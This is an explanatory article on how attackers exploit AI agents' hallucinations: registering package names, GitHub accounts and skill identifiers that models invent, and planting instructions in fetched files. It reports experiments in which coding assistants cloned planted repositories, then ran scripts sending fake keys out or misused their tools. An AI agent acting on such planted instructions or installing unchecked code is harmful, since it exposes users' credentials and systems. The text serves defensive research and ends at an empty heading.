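# Exploiting agent hallucinations to trigger harmful actions

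## What the red teaming guide means by hallucination exploitation

Hallucination exploitation is an attack on AI agents in which someone turns a model's false output into a harmful action. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, of the security company Aikido, registered react-codeshift, a software package name that a language model had made up. The name had by then spread through instructions for AI agents in 237 GitHub repositories. Eriksen's package was empty and did no harm, but in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* he reports one to four downloads a day after the first day, which he attributes to agents following those instructions.

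An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans steps and carries them out through tools such as a terminal or a browser. The model writes a command, the surrounding program runs it and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. A hallucination is output that a model presents as fact but that is false or refers to something that does not exist. When a model hallucinates in a chat, the harm is mostly limited to the reader, who may believe the falsehood but has a chance to check it.

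Huang (2025) illustrates the difference with two requests about quantum computing. A user who asks an ordinary application to summarise recent research gets text back. If the user instead tells an agent to watch the field for a breakthrough in error correction, the agent searches databases, analyses papers, stores what it finds, checks again later and sends an alert itself. If the model misreads an abstract and records a breakthrough that never happened, the agent sends a false alert, keeps the false record in storage and starts its next check from it.

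The danger is easiest to see in software installation. Programmers share code in packages, which a single command can install from a public store called a package registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Nothing in the command shows whether the package's name came from documentation or was invented by a model. If nobody has registered the name, the command fails harmlessly and the agent gets an error message. If an attacker has registered it, the command succeeds and the attacker's code runs with whatever access the agent has. Registering package names that models invent is called slopsquatting. The general form is hallucination squatting, which also covers invented repositories, web domains and skills (add-ons of instructions and code that an agent installs to gain an ability).

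### The guide and its twelve categories

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, with the owner's permission. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* in 2025 as a 62-page manual for doing this to agents. Its lead author, Ken Huang, co-chairs the alliance's AI safety working group. The guide began as an internal research project at DistributedApps.ai and builds on Huang's list of top threats to agents, which he based on earlier work by Vishwas Manral of Precize. The alliance then took on the project jointly with the AI Exchange of OWASP, a non-profit known for its top-ten lists of software vulnerabilities.

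Sources date the guide to either May or August 2025. The alliance's own page gives only 28 May, and Snyk's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2025) still gave that date in November. The August date comes from *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, a summary on a documentation site. The contents it describes match the May text down to the section numbers, and nothing suggests there was a second version.

The twelve threat categories are permission hijacking, bypassing of human or automated checkers, unsafe interactions with critical systems, goal manipulation, hallucination exploitation, the spread of damage from one compromised agent, knowledge base poisoning, memory tampering, attacks on groups of cooperating agents, resource exhaustion, supply chain attacks, and untraceable actions.

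Some lists of agent threats do not give hallucination its own category. Precize's *Top 10 threats and mitigation for AI Agents* (2024), a forerunner of the guide, lists "Agent Hallucination Exploitation" among its deprecated entries because it partly overlaps with OWASP's top ten for language models. It also deprecates knowledge base poisoning and resource exhaustion, but the guide includes all three. OWASP's later top ten for agents, as listed in Security Boulevard's *OWASP Project Publishes List of Top Ten AI Agent Threats* (2025), has no hallucination entry either. The nearest entries are cascading failures, memory and context poisoning, and supply chain vulnerabilities. There is some overlap because the false statement starts in the model, but the tools and permissions that make it exploitable belong to the agent, so testing the model alone will not cover them.

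Huang writes mainly for experienced red teamers and penetration testers and for agent developers, and secondarily for security architects and governance staff. The guide excludes mitigation, risk ranking, threat modelling and traditional application testing. A team can therefore use it to look for a weakness, but won't learn from it how likely an attack is or how to fix the weakness. This scope is slightly inconsistent with the overview, which lists "strategies for improving output accuracy and monitoring" among the results of the hallucination tests. Testers would have to come up with those strategies themselves.

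### Seven groups of tests

Section 4.5 of the guide covers hallucination. In its first group of tests, on induced hallucination, the tester tries to provoke false output. One step is to give the agent a task that lacks a necessary detail and check whether the agent makes one up. Other steps use contradictory data, time pressure, or thousands of synthetic inputs that closely resemble legitimate ones.

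In the tests of hallucination chains, the tester feeds a fabricated result from one task into the next and traces how far the error spreads, including from one agent to another. The tester also checks whether another hallucination can suspend a safeguard that has already taken effect.

To test decision manipulation, the tester gives the agent conflicting sources, one of them fabricated, and sees which it acts on. For output verification, the tester has the agent check a result against an outside source, and also looks for the confidence score at which false outputs start getting through. The monitoring test involves triggering a rare kind of hallucination and reading the logs to see whether the system detected it. If the agent has to respond in real time, the tester also measures the delay that checking adds.

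The protective measures include checkpoints, escalation to a human and fallback systems. A tester disrupts a decision process with a false output and checks whether the fallback takes over. The last group, context-specific exploitation, uses fabrications from the agent's field. For a medical agent, that might be a realistic patient file with an invented drug interaction. The tester then sees whether the agent checks the claim against medical knowledge or relies on its own reasoning.

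These tests are sensible, but the guide only sketches them. Section 4.5 doesn't set a pass mark or a number of repetitions, and it has no sample prompts, although the section on hijacking does. Repetition matters because identical inputs can lead an agent to different actions, as Huang told ReversingLabs, a software security company. If an agent acts on a false output in one of every 50 runs on average, 20 independent runs will show no failure about two times in three (0.98 to the power of 20 is 0.67), and a tester needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The guide's closing pages encourage testers to agree on metrics such as the percentage of successful exploits, but leave the figures to them.

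### Three kinds of falsehood

The tests in section 4.5 mix falsehoods from three sources. A model may invent something when nobody is trying to mislead it. It may also invent something because an attacker designed the input to make it do so, which is an induced hallucination. The tester may instead write a false statement and insert it where the agent expects the output of a tool, a memory or another agent.

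A planted statement of this sort tests whether the agent accepts what it receives. It does not test hallucination, because the model has not made anything up. A model that never hallucinates could still fail every test with planted output by trusting its inputs.

Planting a falsehood is still useful for measuring how an error spreads, because spontaneous hallucinations occur irregularly and the tester needs a known falsehood at a known place. But it would be a mistake to report the result as a hallucination rate. The test measures how often the agent passes on or acts on a falsehood it already has, not how often one would appear without being planted.

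The first group of steps relies on provoking hallucinations, while the steps for chains, decision manipulation and protective measures rely heavily on planted output. The guide hardly covers what agents make up unprovoked. The task with a missing detail comes closest, but no step has the tester give an agent routine work and count what it makes up. This is a serious gap in a category called hallucination exploitation, since slopsquatting depends on what agents invent during routine work.

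The three cases also require different access. An attacker can exploit an ordinary invention without any contact with the victim's agent, by claiming an available name and waiting for the agent to use it. To induce a hallucination, the attacker needs a way to put material in front of the agent, such as a document or a web page. Planting a false output usually takes more, such as write access to the agent's memory or control of another agent that it trusts. This last case overlaps with other categories in the guide. In the section on memory, a tester inserts fabricated context into the agent's memory and observes the follow-up tasks, which is nearly the same exercise as a hallucination chain.

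A model that invents less directly protects against squatting, but does little against planted output, where the agent has to check where a statement came from. Induced hallucination also differs from prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. A filter for hidden instructions may find none in a document that is misleading or incomplete. Once a falsehood spreads to later steps, stored memory or other agents, its origin matters much less. It is then a hallucination cascade, which OWASP also describes as a threat to agents.

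### From an invented name to damage

Section 4.5 gives no success rates or real incidents and does not mention software packages. Section 4.11, on supply chains, does not cover invented package names either. Its tests concern real components that have been compromised. A tester replaces a trusted library with a malicious version, or introduces a compromised plugin, and checks whether the agent's defences respond. Another step has the agent verify the integrity of third-party libraries, with cryptographic checks where they apply. These checks show that a file is the one its publisher released, so a slopsquatted package passes them because the attacker is its publisher.

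*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems from the American non-profit MITRE, gives a better description of the attack. The two relevant entries date from 12 March 2025, eleven weeks before the guide came out. In "Discover LLM Hallucinations", an adversary asks models for packages, commands, web addresses, organisation names or email addresses and notes which ones don't exist. In "Publish Hallucinated Entities", the adversary creates one of these missing entities, and the attack proceeds when a victim interacts with it. MITRE adds that different models have produced the same hallucinations, so an attacker can study one model and reach the users of another. *ATLAS* grades techniques as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. Both of these techniques are graded Demonstrated, while jailbreaks and deepfakes are graded Realized.

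For hallucination squatting, the chance that a given request ends in harm is the product of four conditional chances:

P(harm) = P(invented) × P(held | invented) × P(fetched | invented and held) × P(damage | invented, held and fetched)

The first factor is the chance that the model invents a name. The second is the chance that an attacker controls that name, and the third is the chance that the agent fetches the content under that name without a check. The last is the chance that the content does damage, which depends on the attacker's code and the agent's permissions. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, so a defender can stop the attack at whichever step is easiest to block.

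The first link held for Eriksen's package, but the second failed because a researcher claimed the name before any attacker did. The third may well have held. The install command he studied asks for confirmation before it downloads an unknown package, and he says agents approve, as most people would. The package was empty, so the fourth factor was zero. His evidence that agents downloaded it is indirect, because download counts do not identify the downloader. He infers that agents were responsible because other packages of this kind get 60 to 100 downloads from mirrors and security scanners on the first day and then none, while this one kept getting a few.

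The conditions in the formula matter because attackers choose which names to register. Suppose a model produces 2,000 invented references, where 1,000 are different names that occur once each and the other 1,000 are all the same name. An attacker who registers only the repeated name holds about 0.1% of the distinct names but half of the invented references. A survey of how many distinct invented names are registered would therefore badly understate the second factor. For the same reason, multiplying an invention rate from one study by an installation rate from another is valid only if both rates concern the same sort of names, models and agents.

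A low chance of harm per request is not necessarily reassuring. If it were one in a million (an invented figure), ten million requests would still produce ten incidents on average, and the attacker would need to register only the same few packages however many agents installed them.

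## Software packages that models invent and attackers register

In slopsquatting, an attacker asks one or more models many programming questions, collects the package names in the answers and checks which ones are missing from the registry. The attacker then uploads a malicious package under one of those names and waits for a model to suggest the same name to a developer or an agent. On npm, a package can run code during installation, before anyone uses it.

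Attackers need no special access, because PyPI and npm let anyone with an email address upload packages and do not review first uploads. The main expense is querying the models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,160 for a survey of five models with roughly 40,000 prompts each. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack, and Andrew Nesbitt popularised it, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

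Typosquatting is the older trick of registering a misspelling of a popular package and waiting for someone to mistype the name. A registry can defend against it by comparing names, because the misspelling has to be close to a real one. Durnas explains in *What is Slopsquatting?* that npm refuses new names that are too similar to existing packages. Invented names, however, are often not close to any real name. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) counted how many single-character changes separate 76,489 invented Python names from the nearest real one. Only 13.4% were one or two changes away, and 48.6% were six or more. They also found that 8.7% of the Python names belonged to real JavaScript packages on npm.

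The names that several models invent look more like typos. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invent, and 54 of them are a single change away from a registered package. But the two registries together hold about five million names, so an invented name can easily be that close to a registered one by chance.

### Why the same names come back

An attacker can exploit an invented package name only if a model generates it again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. So about 70% of the names that reappeared at all did so every time, and an attacker can find these dependable names by repeating each prompt just a few times.

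Many of the invented names seem to be the model's most probable answer rather than random slips. A model writes by choosing among likely next tokens (word fragments). Limiting the choice to the most likely ones should have removed rare errors, but when the team tried this, the rate of invention rose slightly. Models are also not just remembering deleted packages, which accounted for only 0.17% of the invented names.

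Invented names recur less often across models. In the 2024 data, 81% of the distinct names each came from only one model. Churilov suggests that some names are shared because tutorials and forum posts may refer to a package by an informal name, and model developers all train on much the same web pages. Another suggested reason is that models may apply a naming convention to packages that don't follow it. Both explanations are plausible, but no one has tested either yet.

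### How often models invent packages

The usual baseline is a study by Spracklen and colleagues, presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. To identify the packages, they mostly asked each model afterwards which ones it would need, because an import line names a module, which can differ from the package that contains it. The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist. The average rate of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for the commercial models, all three from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

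In April 2026 Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models, collecting one answer per prompt and 199,840 answers in all. In version 4 of the paper, from November 2026, Churilov checks the package names against the live registries by two methods, in two rounds. A name counts as invented only if no package had that name when the model produced it.

| Model | Invented, share of package mentions | Python | JavaScript | Answers with an invented name | Refusals |
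|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

These rates are about the same as those of commercial models in 2024, and DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five with open weights, no longer stands out. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest per answer, mainly because it refused or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Every model has a higher rate in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of 2024.

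The matching percentages make the comparison with 2024 look closer than it is. Churilov took names from install commands and import lines in the answers, while most of the 2024 names came from follow-up questions about packages. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would lower their rates. Rates also depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Invented names made up 2.3% to 3.1% of mentions for questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, but 4.8% to 5.4% for questions written by a model. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) found rates of 0% to 10% on routine coding with models that run locally, and 40% to 73% on prompts they had designed as bait. Churilov did not test agents that can look packages up, which might invent far fewer names.

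Many pages still repeat Churilov's older figures: a range of 4.62% to 6.10%, 127 names common to all five models, and 53 of those open to registration. Versions 1 to 3 of the paper compared names with package lists from 2025, so they counted newer packages as invented. They also treated the names in correct import lines as package names. Python programs import the package opencv-python as cv2, for example. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corrections removed 296 of 1,394 supposed inventions, including 189 import names of real packages.

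The figure of 127 was also a miscount. The stored data contain 139 names, of which 104 remained after the new checks, 88 on PyPI and 16 on npm. The figure of 53 was the sum of 41 names that PyPI's security team considered open to registration and 12 names from the security company Socket. Churilov gives no replacement for the 53 because the PyPI part of the list has changed and PyPI did not say which 41 names it meant.

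### Who registers the names

Churilov meant to keep the list of shared names private but mistakenly put it in a public repository, where it stayed from 30 April to 7 November 2026. This made it possible to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. By November, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%), including 1 of the 104 on the public list and 24 of the 2,178 others. In the main comparison, which Churilov fixed in advance and limited to similar names, people had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones.

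Publication therefore had no detectable effect, and the 95% interval rules out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points. But the test was weak, because an open archive containing the list had only 20 downloads and the samples were so small that the study could reliably detect only a jump from 1% to about 10.5%. A list that circulated widely among attackers might have a very different effect.

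Researchers and defenders also register such names, so registration alone does not show malice. One of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. npm holds 13 of these with placeholder packages, which prevent anyone else from registering them. The other ten were on PyPI, where the packages are gone.

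These figures give a rough average. If 5% of package mentions are invented and someone registers 1.1% of invented names within six months, about one mention in 1,800 leads to a newly registered name (0.05 × 0.011 = 0.00055). But some invented names appear far more often than others, and the estimate holds only if all are equally common. In Churilov's data, the 104 shared names are 4.6% of the distinct names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. They average 26 mentions each, against 1.7 for the rest.

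An attacker would start with the names that models invent most often. Four of these 104 names are in a part of npm that belongs to an organisation, where outsiders can't publish. The other 100 account for 40% of mentions of invented packages, so someone who registered them all would catch about one package mention in 50 instead of one in 1,800. Registry rules would block some of these names, so the actual maximum is lower.

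The average is an even poorer guide to the risk from any single name. If a question leads a model to invent the same package name nearly every time, the risk to a user who asks it depends almost entirely on who owns that name, whatever the rate across 40,000 other prompts.

### Three packages

The best-known case is huggingface-cli. Bar Lanyado began studying invented packages in an earlier job at Vulcan Cyber. His *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* recalls that GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended at least one such package for almost 30% of the 457 questions he tested there. At Lasso Security, he noticed that models kept giving the command "pip install huggingface-cli", although the real tool comes with a package called huggingface_hub. He uploaded an empty package under the invented name, along with a dummy package to show how many downloads came from automatic scanners. ITPro's *Hackers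 take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages* reports more than 30,000 authentic downloads in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024 and adds that it is unclear whether generated code caused them.

That doubt is justified because, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Alibaba had the wrong command in the installation instructions for one of its public projects. Anyone who followed those instructions would have added to the count without asking a model. The dummy package helps to subtract scanners from the count, but it doesn't help to distinguish people who followed Alibaba's instructions from those who took a model's advice.

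The origin of react-codeshift, the package that Eriksen registered defensively in January 2026, is much clearer. Eriksen traced the name to a single commit of 17 October 2025, which added 47 model-written skills to a public repository. The name combines those of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. All 237 repositories that contained it go back to that commit, mostly as direct copies, and one user had put it into more than 30 projects. The name therefore reached 237 repositories because one invention was copied without being checked, not because models invented it repeatedly.

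The third name, unused-imports, did carry malware. Koi Security found it in October 2025 in a campaign it calls PhantomRaven, which included 126 npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads in total. The packages looked harmless and listed no dependencies on npm's website, but during installation they fetched a program that stole passwords and access tokens from the attacker's server. The real package is called eslint-plugin-unused-imports, and Koi argues that the attacker chose such names because models suggest them. OSV's *MAL-2025-48781* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, confirms that unused-imports contained malware but does not confirm why the attacker chose the name.

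There is little evidence for the motive. A person could drop the prefix as easily as a model could. Many other names on Koi's list include company names such as Airbnb, GitLab and CrowdStrike, which would suit an attack on companies' internal packages better than one that exploits names invented by models. Durnas reports that unused-imports still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026 and thinks slopsquatting is happening, but says the attackers' intentions can't be proved. The person behind the packages later told the security company Endor Labs that they were research, according to the software testing company testRigor, although nothing in the packages indicated this.

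Koi also says it found victims who had installed the packages on a model's recommendation. It names none of them, and its evidence is that other packages listed the malicious ones as dependencies. That shows that someone used the packages, but not where they got the name. None of the three cases includes a confirmed compromise through a package name that a model invented. The evidence does show that models repeat such names, that people and probably agents install packages with those names, and that malware has been published under names that models suggest.

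### Checking packages before installation

Checking that a package exists before installing it does very little against slopsquatting, because a package that an attacker has registered passes. The check is still worth making when someone writes instructions that others will copy, because it would have stopped react-codeshift at the first commit.

A list of approved packages works better, provided that people decide what goes on it, because an attacker can't add a package to the list just by uploading it. Spracklen and colleagues call such lists blunt and point out that they need constant updating. Churilov corrected for 161 names that were missing from the 2025 package lists but had packages by the time the models suggested them. An approved list of that age would have blocked all 161, including any useful ones.

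An age check refuses packages that are too new. This gives others time to find the malware, so the check's value depends on how quickly they do. npm removed 21 PhantomRaven packages in August 2025, the month the campaign began. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* reports that the attacker uploaded 80 more in September and October, and that at least 80 were still active when Koi published its report on 29 October. A minimum age of one week would probably have let many of them through. A minimum of three months would have blocked nearly all of them up to that point, but also every genuine new package. An attacker can also register a name and wait until the package is old enough to pass, since the models will keep suggesting that name.

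Raj and Sahu's detector first checks that a package exists, then passes ten features of its name and registry record to a trained classifier, which can reject a package that exists but looks suspicious. Across 300 prompts, 76% of runs ended in code without invented packages. This figure does not measure how well the classifier would recognise a real attacker's package.

### Making models invent less

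Other defences act on the model. The table gives the share of invented packages for two small open models. The restricted decoding figures come from Liu and colleagues, and the rest come from Spracklen and colleagues.

| Method | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Adding relevant real packages to the prompt | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Asking the model to check its own answer | 13.04% | 25.51% |
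| Further training on valid answers | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| Restricted decoding | 0% | 0% |

Further training was effective but expensive. DeepSeek-Coder's score on a standard programming test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, which few users would accept.

Restricted decoding prevents the model from writing an unlisted package name. In *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a program watches the output for an install command. Once the model starts on the package name, the program blocks every token that could not lead to a name on the list, and lets the name end only where a listed name ends. Answers took 7% to 28% longer on average, and scores on the programming test did not change. The zero rate of invented names follows from the design and depends on the quality of the list. A model that was about to invent a package must write a listed name instead, which may be real but wrong for the task.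 So far the method covers only "pip install" commands in chat answers, not files that list a project's dependencies or the full workflow of an agent. It also requires control over how the model generates text, which customers of a commercial model usually lack.

Unlearning is meant to stop the model itself from inventing package names. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model answers programming prompts and a checker looks up each package it names. Training then makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to the model's earlier output. When a prompt no longer produces invented names, the model rewords it and the cycle repeats. The share of invented packages fell from 21.23% to 2.56% in a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and from 27.75% to 6.13% in one with 16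 billion. Average coding scores rose from 67.0% to 68.6% in the smaller model and fell from 77.4% to 73.2% in the larger. The 40 test prompts were variants of the 20 training prompts, so it is not yet clear how far the effect extends to unrelated tasks.

Unlearning and restricted decoding both need a reference for which package names are real. If that reference is the live registry, an attacker can change it by registering a name. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning in the unlearning paper. Once the attacker's package exists, the checker labels its name as valid, and training makes the model more likely to recommend it, without any warning. Restricted decoding has the same weakness, because a routine update of its list of valid names would add the attacker's. The measured rate of invented names would also fall, since the attacker's name would no longer count as invented.

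Churilov's 1.1% suggests that this would affect few names, but an attacker would pick the common ones. Spracklen and colleagues recommend training only on a copy of the registry audited for such registrations. A copy from before April 2026 would have excluded all 25 names registered during Churilov's study, but not any malicious package already there unnoticed.

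## Invented repositories, agent skills and web domains

A package has a single name, but a project on GitHub, the largest public code host, is identified by both its owner's account and its own name. People tend to remember only the project's name, so when a user tells a coding agent to clone a project (download a copy), the agent often has to guess the owner. If it names an account that doesn't exist, an attacker can register that account, add a project with the right name and wait for other agents to make the same guess.

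Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, had already found that code written by GPT and Llama models refers to invented GitHub accounts and web domains that anyone could register. They were concerned with developers who copy such code into their own software. An agent also downloads the project and may read its files as guidance on what to do next, so an attacker who writes those files can steer it by prompt injection without sending the victim anything.

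In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) call this attack adversarial HalluSquatting and test it on nine products. They argue that an attacker could use a single squatted name to assemble a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under the attacker's control, though they did not build one.

### Guessing who owns a project

The researchers chose ten projects from 2025 that were trending on GitHub and five well-known ones from 2013 to 2018. They asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the command to clone each project, 100 times per model and project. The models had no web access. They gave the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers for the recent projects and 0.9% for the old ones. In 53 of the 60 combinations of model and recent project, the model never gave the right owner.

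Spira and colleagues think the difference comes from training data, because models output the right owner only for projects that existed before their training ended. Newly popular projects are therefore the best targets, since many people want them and their owners aren't yet in the models' training data.

Most wrong answers are useless to an attacker. Depending on the model, 34% to 64% of answers named an existing account unrelated to the project, which nobody else can register. Others contained a placeholder such as "username". Of the 6,000 answers on recent projects, 27% named an account that was available to register, and this share ranged from 2.8% to 58% across projects.

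These errors are easy to predict because all six models sometimes repeat the project's name as the owner's name. In 26 of the 60 combinations, one address made up more than half of the answers. Answers overlapped less between models. Of 1,616 distinct addresses, only 18 could be registered by an attacker and came from two or more models.

### From the wrong repository to a harmful action

For the full attack, the researchers used one more project, which makes Apple's AirPods work with other companies' devices. They registered the account name that models most often invented for it and uploaded a harmless copy of the project. Then they asked six coding assistants to clone the project by name, running each test 20 times. According to the paper's ethics section, they added harmful instructions only afterwards, to the downloaded copy on their own machine. In their description of the experiment,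 which differs slightly, they briefly placed the harmful files in the repository itself.

Some assistants read the project's introductory file right after cloning the repository, while others read it only when the user asked how to run the project. In the script tests, the goal was for the agent to run a program that collected fake access keys, planted for the test, and sent them to the researchers' server. In the tool tests, the goal was for the agent to misuse its own functions, for example by sending out a summary of the conversation.

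| Assistant | Model | Test | Fetched the planted copy | Then did the harmful action | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Script | 7 of 20 | 5 of 7 | 25% |
| Cursor | GPT-5.2 Codex | Tool | 7 of 20 | 4 of 7 | 20% |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | Script | 17 of 20 | 6 of 17 | 30% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | Script | 10 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 20% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | Tool | 10 of 20 | 7 of 10 | 35% |
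| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | Script | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | Script | 7 of 20 | 7 of 7 | 35% |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | Script | 11 of 20 | 9 of 11 | 45% |

(For Cline, the paper prints 9 of 20 in the second-last column, which matches the overall rate only if it counts all trials.)

The results for Cursor with Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how the rates fit the four-link chain from invention to damage. The researchers held the invented name themselves, so the probability of the second link, that an attacker holds the name, was 1. Cursor invented the name and fetched from it in 7 of 20 trials (35%), and the harmful action followed in 5 of those 7 (71%), which gives an overall rate of 0.35 × 0.71, or 25%. The risk for an ordinary user would be this rate multiplied by the chance that an attacker holds the name, which the experiment did not measure. With only 20 trials,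 the 95% interval around 25% runs from about 11% to 47%, so the ranking of the assistants is unreliable.

The AirPods project was also an unusually good target. The address the researchers registered made up an average of 57% of answers across the six models. For the ten recent projects, the most common answer averaged 14% to 35%, and for half of those projects an attacker could not have registered it. The overall rates of 20% to 65% therefore apply to a well-chosen target, though a real attacker would also look for a good one.

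### Skills with two names

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that runs on the user's computer and can use its terminal and files by default. It installs skills from ClawHub, a marketplace with more than 56,000 of them. Each skill has a title for people and a unique identifier for installing it, and the two can differ a lot. For example, the skill titled "Google Calendar" has the identifier gcalcli-calendar. Users normally ask for a skill by its title, so the agent has to work out the identifier.

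Spira and colleagues found two ways the agent gets the identifier wrong. It may drop a word from the name, most often "skill", or build an identifier from a title that doesn't match the real identifier. They tested seven skills of each kind on OpenClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6, asking for each skill ten times. In 127 of the 140 installs, the agent used an identifier that belonged to no skill until the researchers registered a harmless copy under it. The other 13 installs were correct.

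The researchers picked these 14 skills because their names looked error-prone, so the error rate of 127 in 140 doesn't apply to ClawHub as a whole. But one of the skills had 212,000 installs, and across four different models running OpenClaw, 38 of 40 requests for it led to the same wrong identifier.

Part of the cause is ClawHub's file of installation instructions for agents, which repeats the word "skill" so often that models seem to treat it as filler. When the team gave the file to six chat models and asked what command an assistant should run, 48 of 60 answers dropped the word. When the team replaced the word throughout the file, the number fell to 17, though Claude Opus 4.6 still made the mistake every time. ClawHub could probably prevent many of these errors by rewriting the file, but the test used meaningless replacement words, so a usable version would need its own test.

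Full attacks on OpenClaw and two related assistants, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, succeeded 40% to 100% of the time. The team calculated these rates by multiplying how often an assistant installed the harmless copy by how often it carried out the attack in a separate test, which used a harmful skill on the team's own machine. The 40% rate came from OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 Codex, which always installed the planted skill but ran its hidden program in only 4 of 10 trials. GPT-5.4 Codex was the only model that fully inspected a skill's scripts before running them.

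Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, tested what happens when a user describes a need and asks for a recommendation without naming a skill. They sent 15,000 prompts to 12 combinations of models and agents and looked up every recommended name in the skill registries and on GitHub. Between 6.5% and 62.0% of the distinct names did not exist. These percentages are based on distinct names, not requests, so they can't be compared with the install rates on OpenClaw.

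The average was 29.4% for prompts based on descriptions of real skills and 43.1% for questions from developer forums. Many of the forum questions had no matching skill, so the correct answer was to recommend nothing, which the prompts explicitly allowed.

### Searching before fetching

A model can search the web to find out who owns a project. Spira and colleagues ran 1,500 clone requests in the command-line version of Cursor, using three models that could search the web or not. Of the 1,381 runs that produced a usable address, 36.2% gave the wrong one. The address was wrong in 6.6% of runs with a search (62 of 939) and 99.1% of runs without one (438 of 442).

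The models chose when to search, so this comparison doesn't cleanly measure the effect of searching. They may have searched more often when the answer was easy to find. But few of those answers would have been right without a search, since without web access Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the wrong owner for recent projects in 96.5% of answers and GPT-5.2 did so in 85.7%. The researchers also varied the wording of the request, which the models could not choose. The table shows how often two of the models searched and how often they were wrong, averaged over five recent projects.

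| Request | Gemini 3 Flash: searched | Gemini 3 Flash: wrong | Claude Sonnet 4.5: searched | Claude Sonnet 4.5: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "clone X" | 99% | 12% | 21% | 79% |
| "I need to clone X" | 95% | 13% | 53% | 49% |
| "print a shell command to clone X" | 2% | 98% | 49% | 50% |

Errors rose almost exactly in step with the drop in searches, and the same wording could make one model search and another guess. So relying on users to phrase their requests safely would be unwise. Spira and colleagues suggest instead building the agent so that its download tool does not run until a search has taken place.

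Requiring a search would not reduce the error rate to 6.6% in every case. When asked to "clone X" for one project whose name was easy to confuse with others, Gemini 3 Flash searched every time and still gave the wrong owner in 55% of runs.

Most of the systems that Yuan and colleagues tested could search the web and were told to do so, but they still invented skill names. Many of these names were ordinary phrases or the names of familiar tools, so a web search returned many results without showing whether a skill of that name existed. Giving the model matching entries from a catalogue of real skills worked far better, cutting the rate of invented names from 40.8% to 3.2%. But even the best-defended system named the right skill only about one time in six, and it was safe mostly because it often recommended nothing.

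Sometimes the official source is wrong. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a test in which researchers at an Israeli start-up scanned 6,214 web domains of large companies and defence contractors for llms.txt files, which websites provide for AI agents to read. On 120 sites, the file pointed to a package or domain that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of these names and uploaded packages that reported back when a machine ran them. The first report came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Records of what started each installation showed that coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, were involved.

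No model invented these names, so this was not hallucination squatting. Searching for the names would not have helped either, since it would have led to the company's own documentation. The test is still the best evidence so far that agents inside real companies install and run whatever someone publishes under an unclaimed name. The download counts for react-codeshift only suggested this.

Error rates can change quickly with product updates. With Gemini 3 Flash, the January 2026 version of Cursor CLI gave the wrong owner for the AirPods project in 65% to 75% of runs. The April version searched in 95% of runs when told to "clone" the project, and its error rate fell to 5.6%. When asked to "print" the command, it was still wrong in 90% of runs. The newest software in the study dates from spring 2026, and nobody appears to have published a retest on late-2026 models, so current rates could be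 much lower.

### Who should fix it

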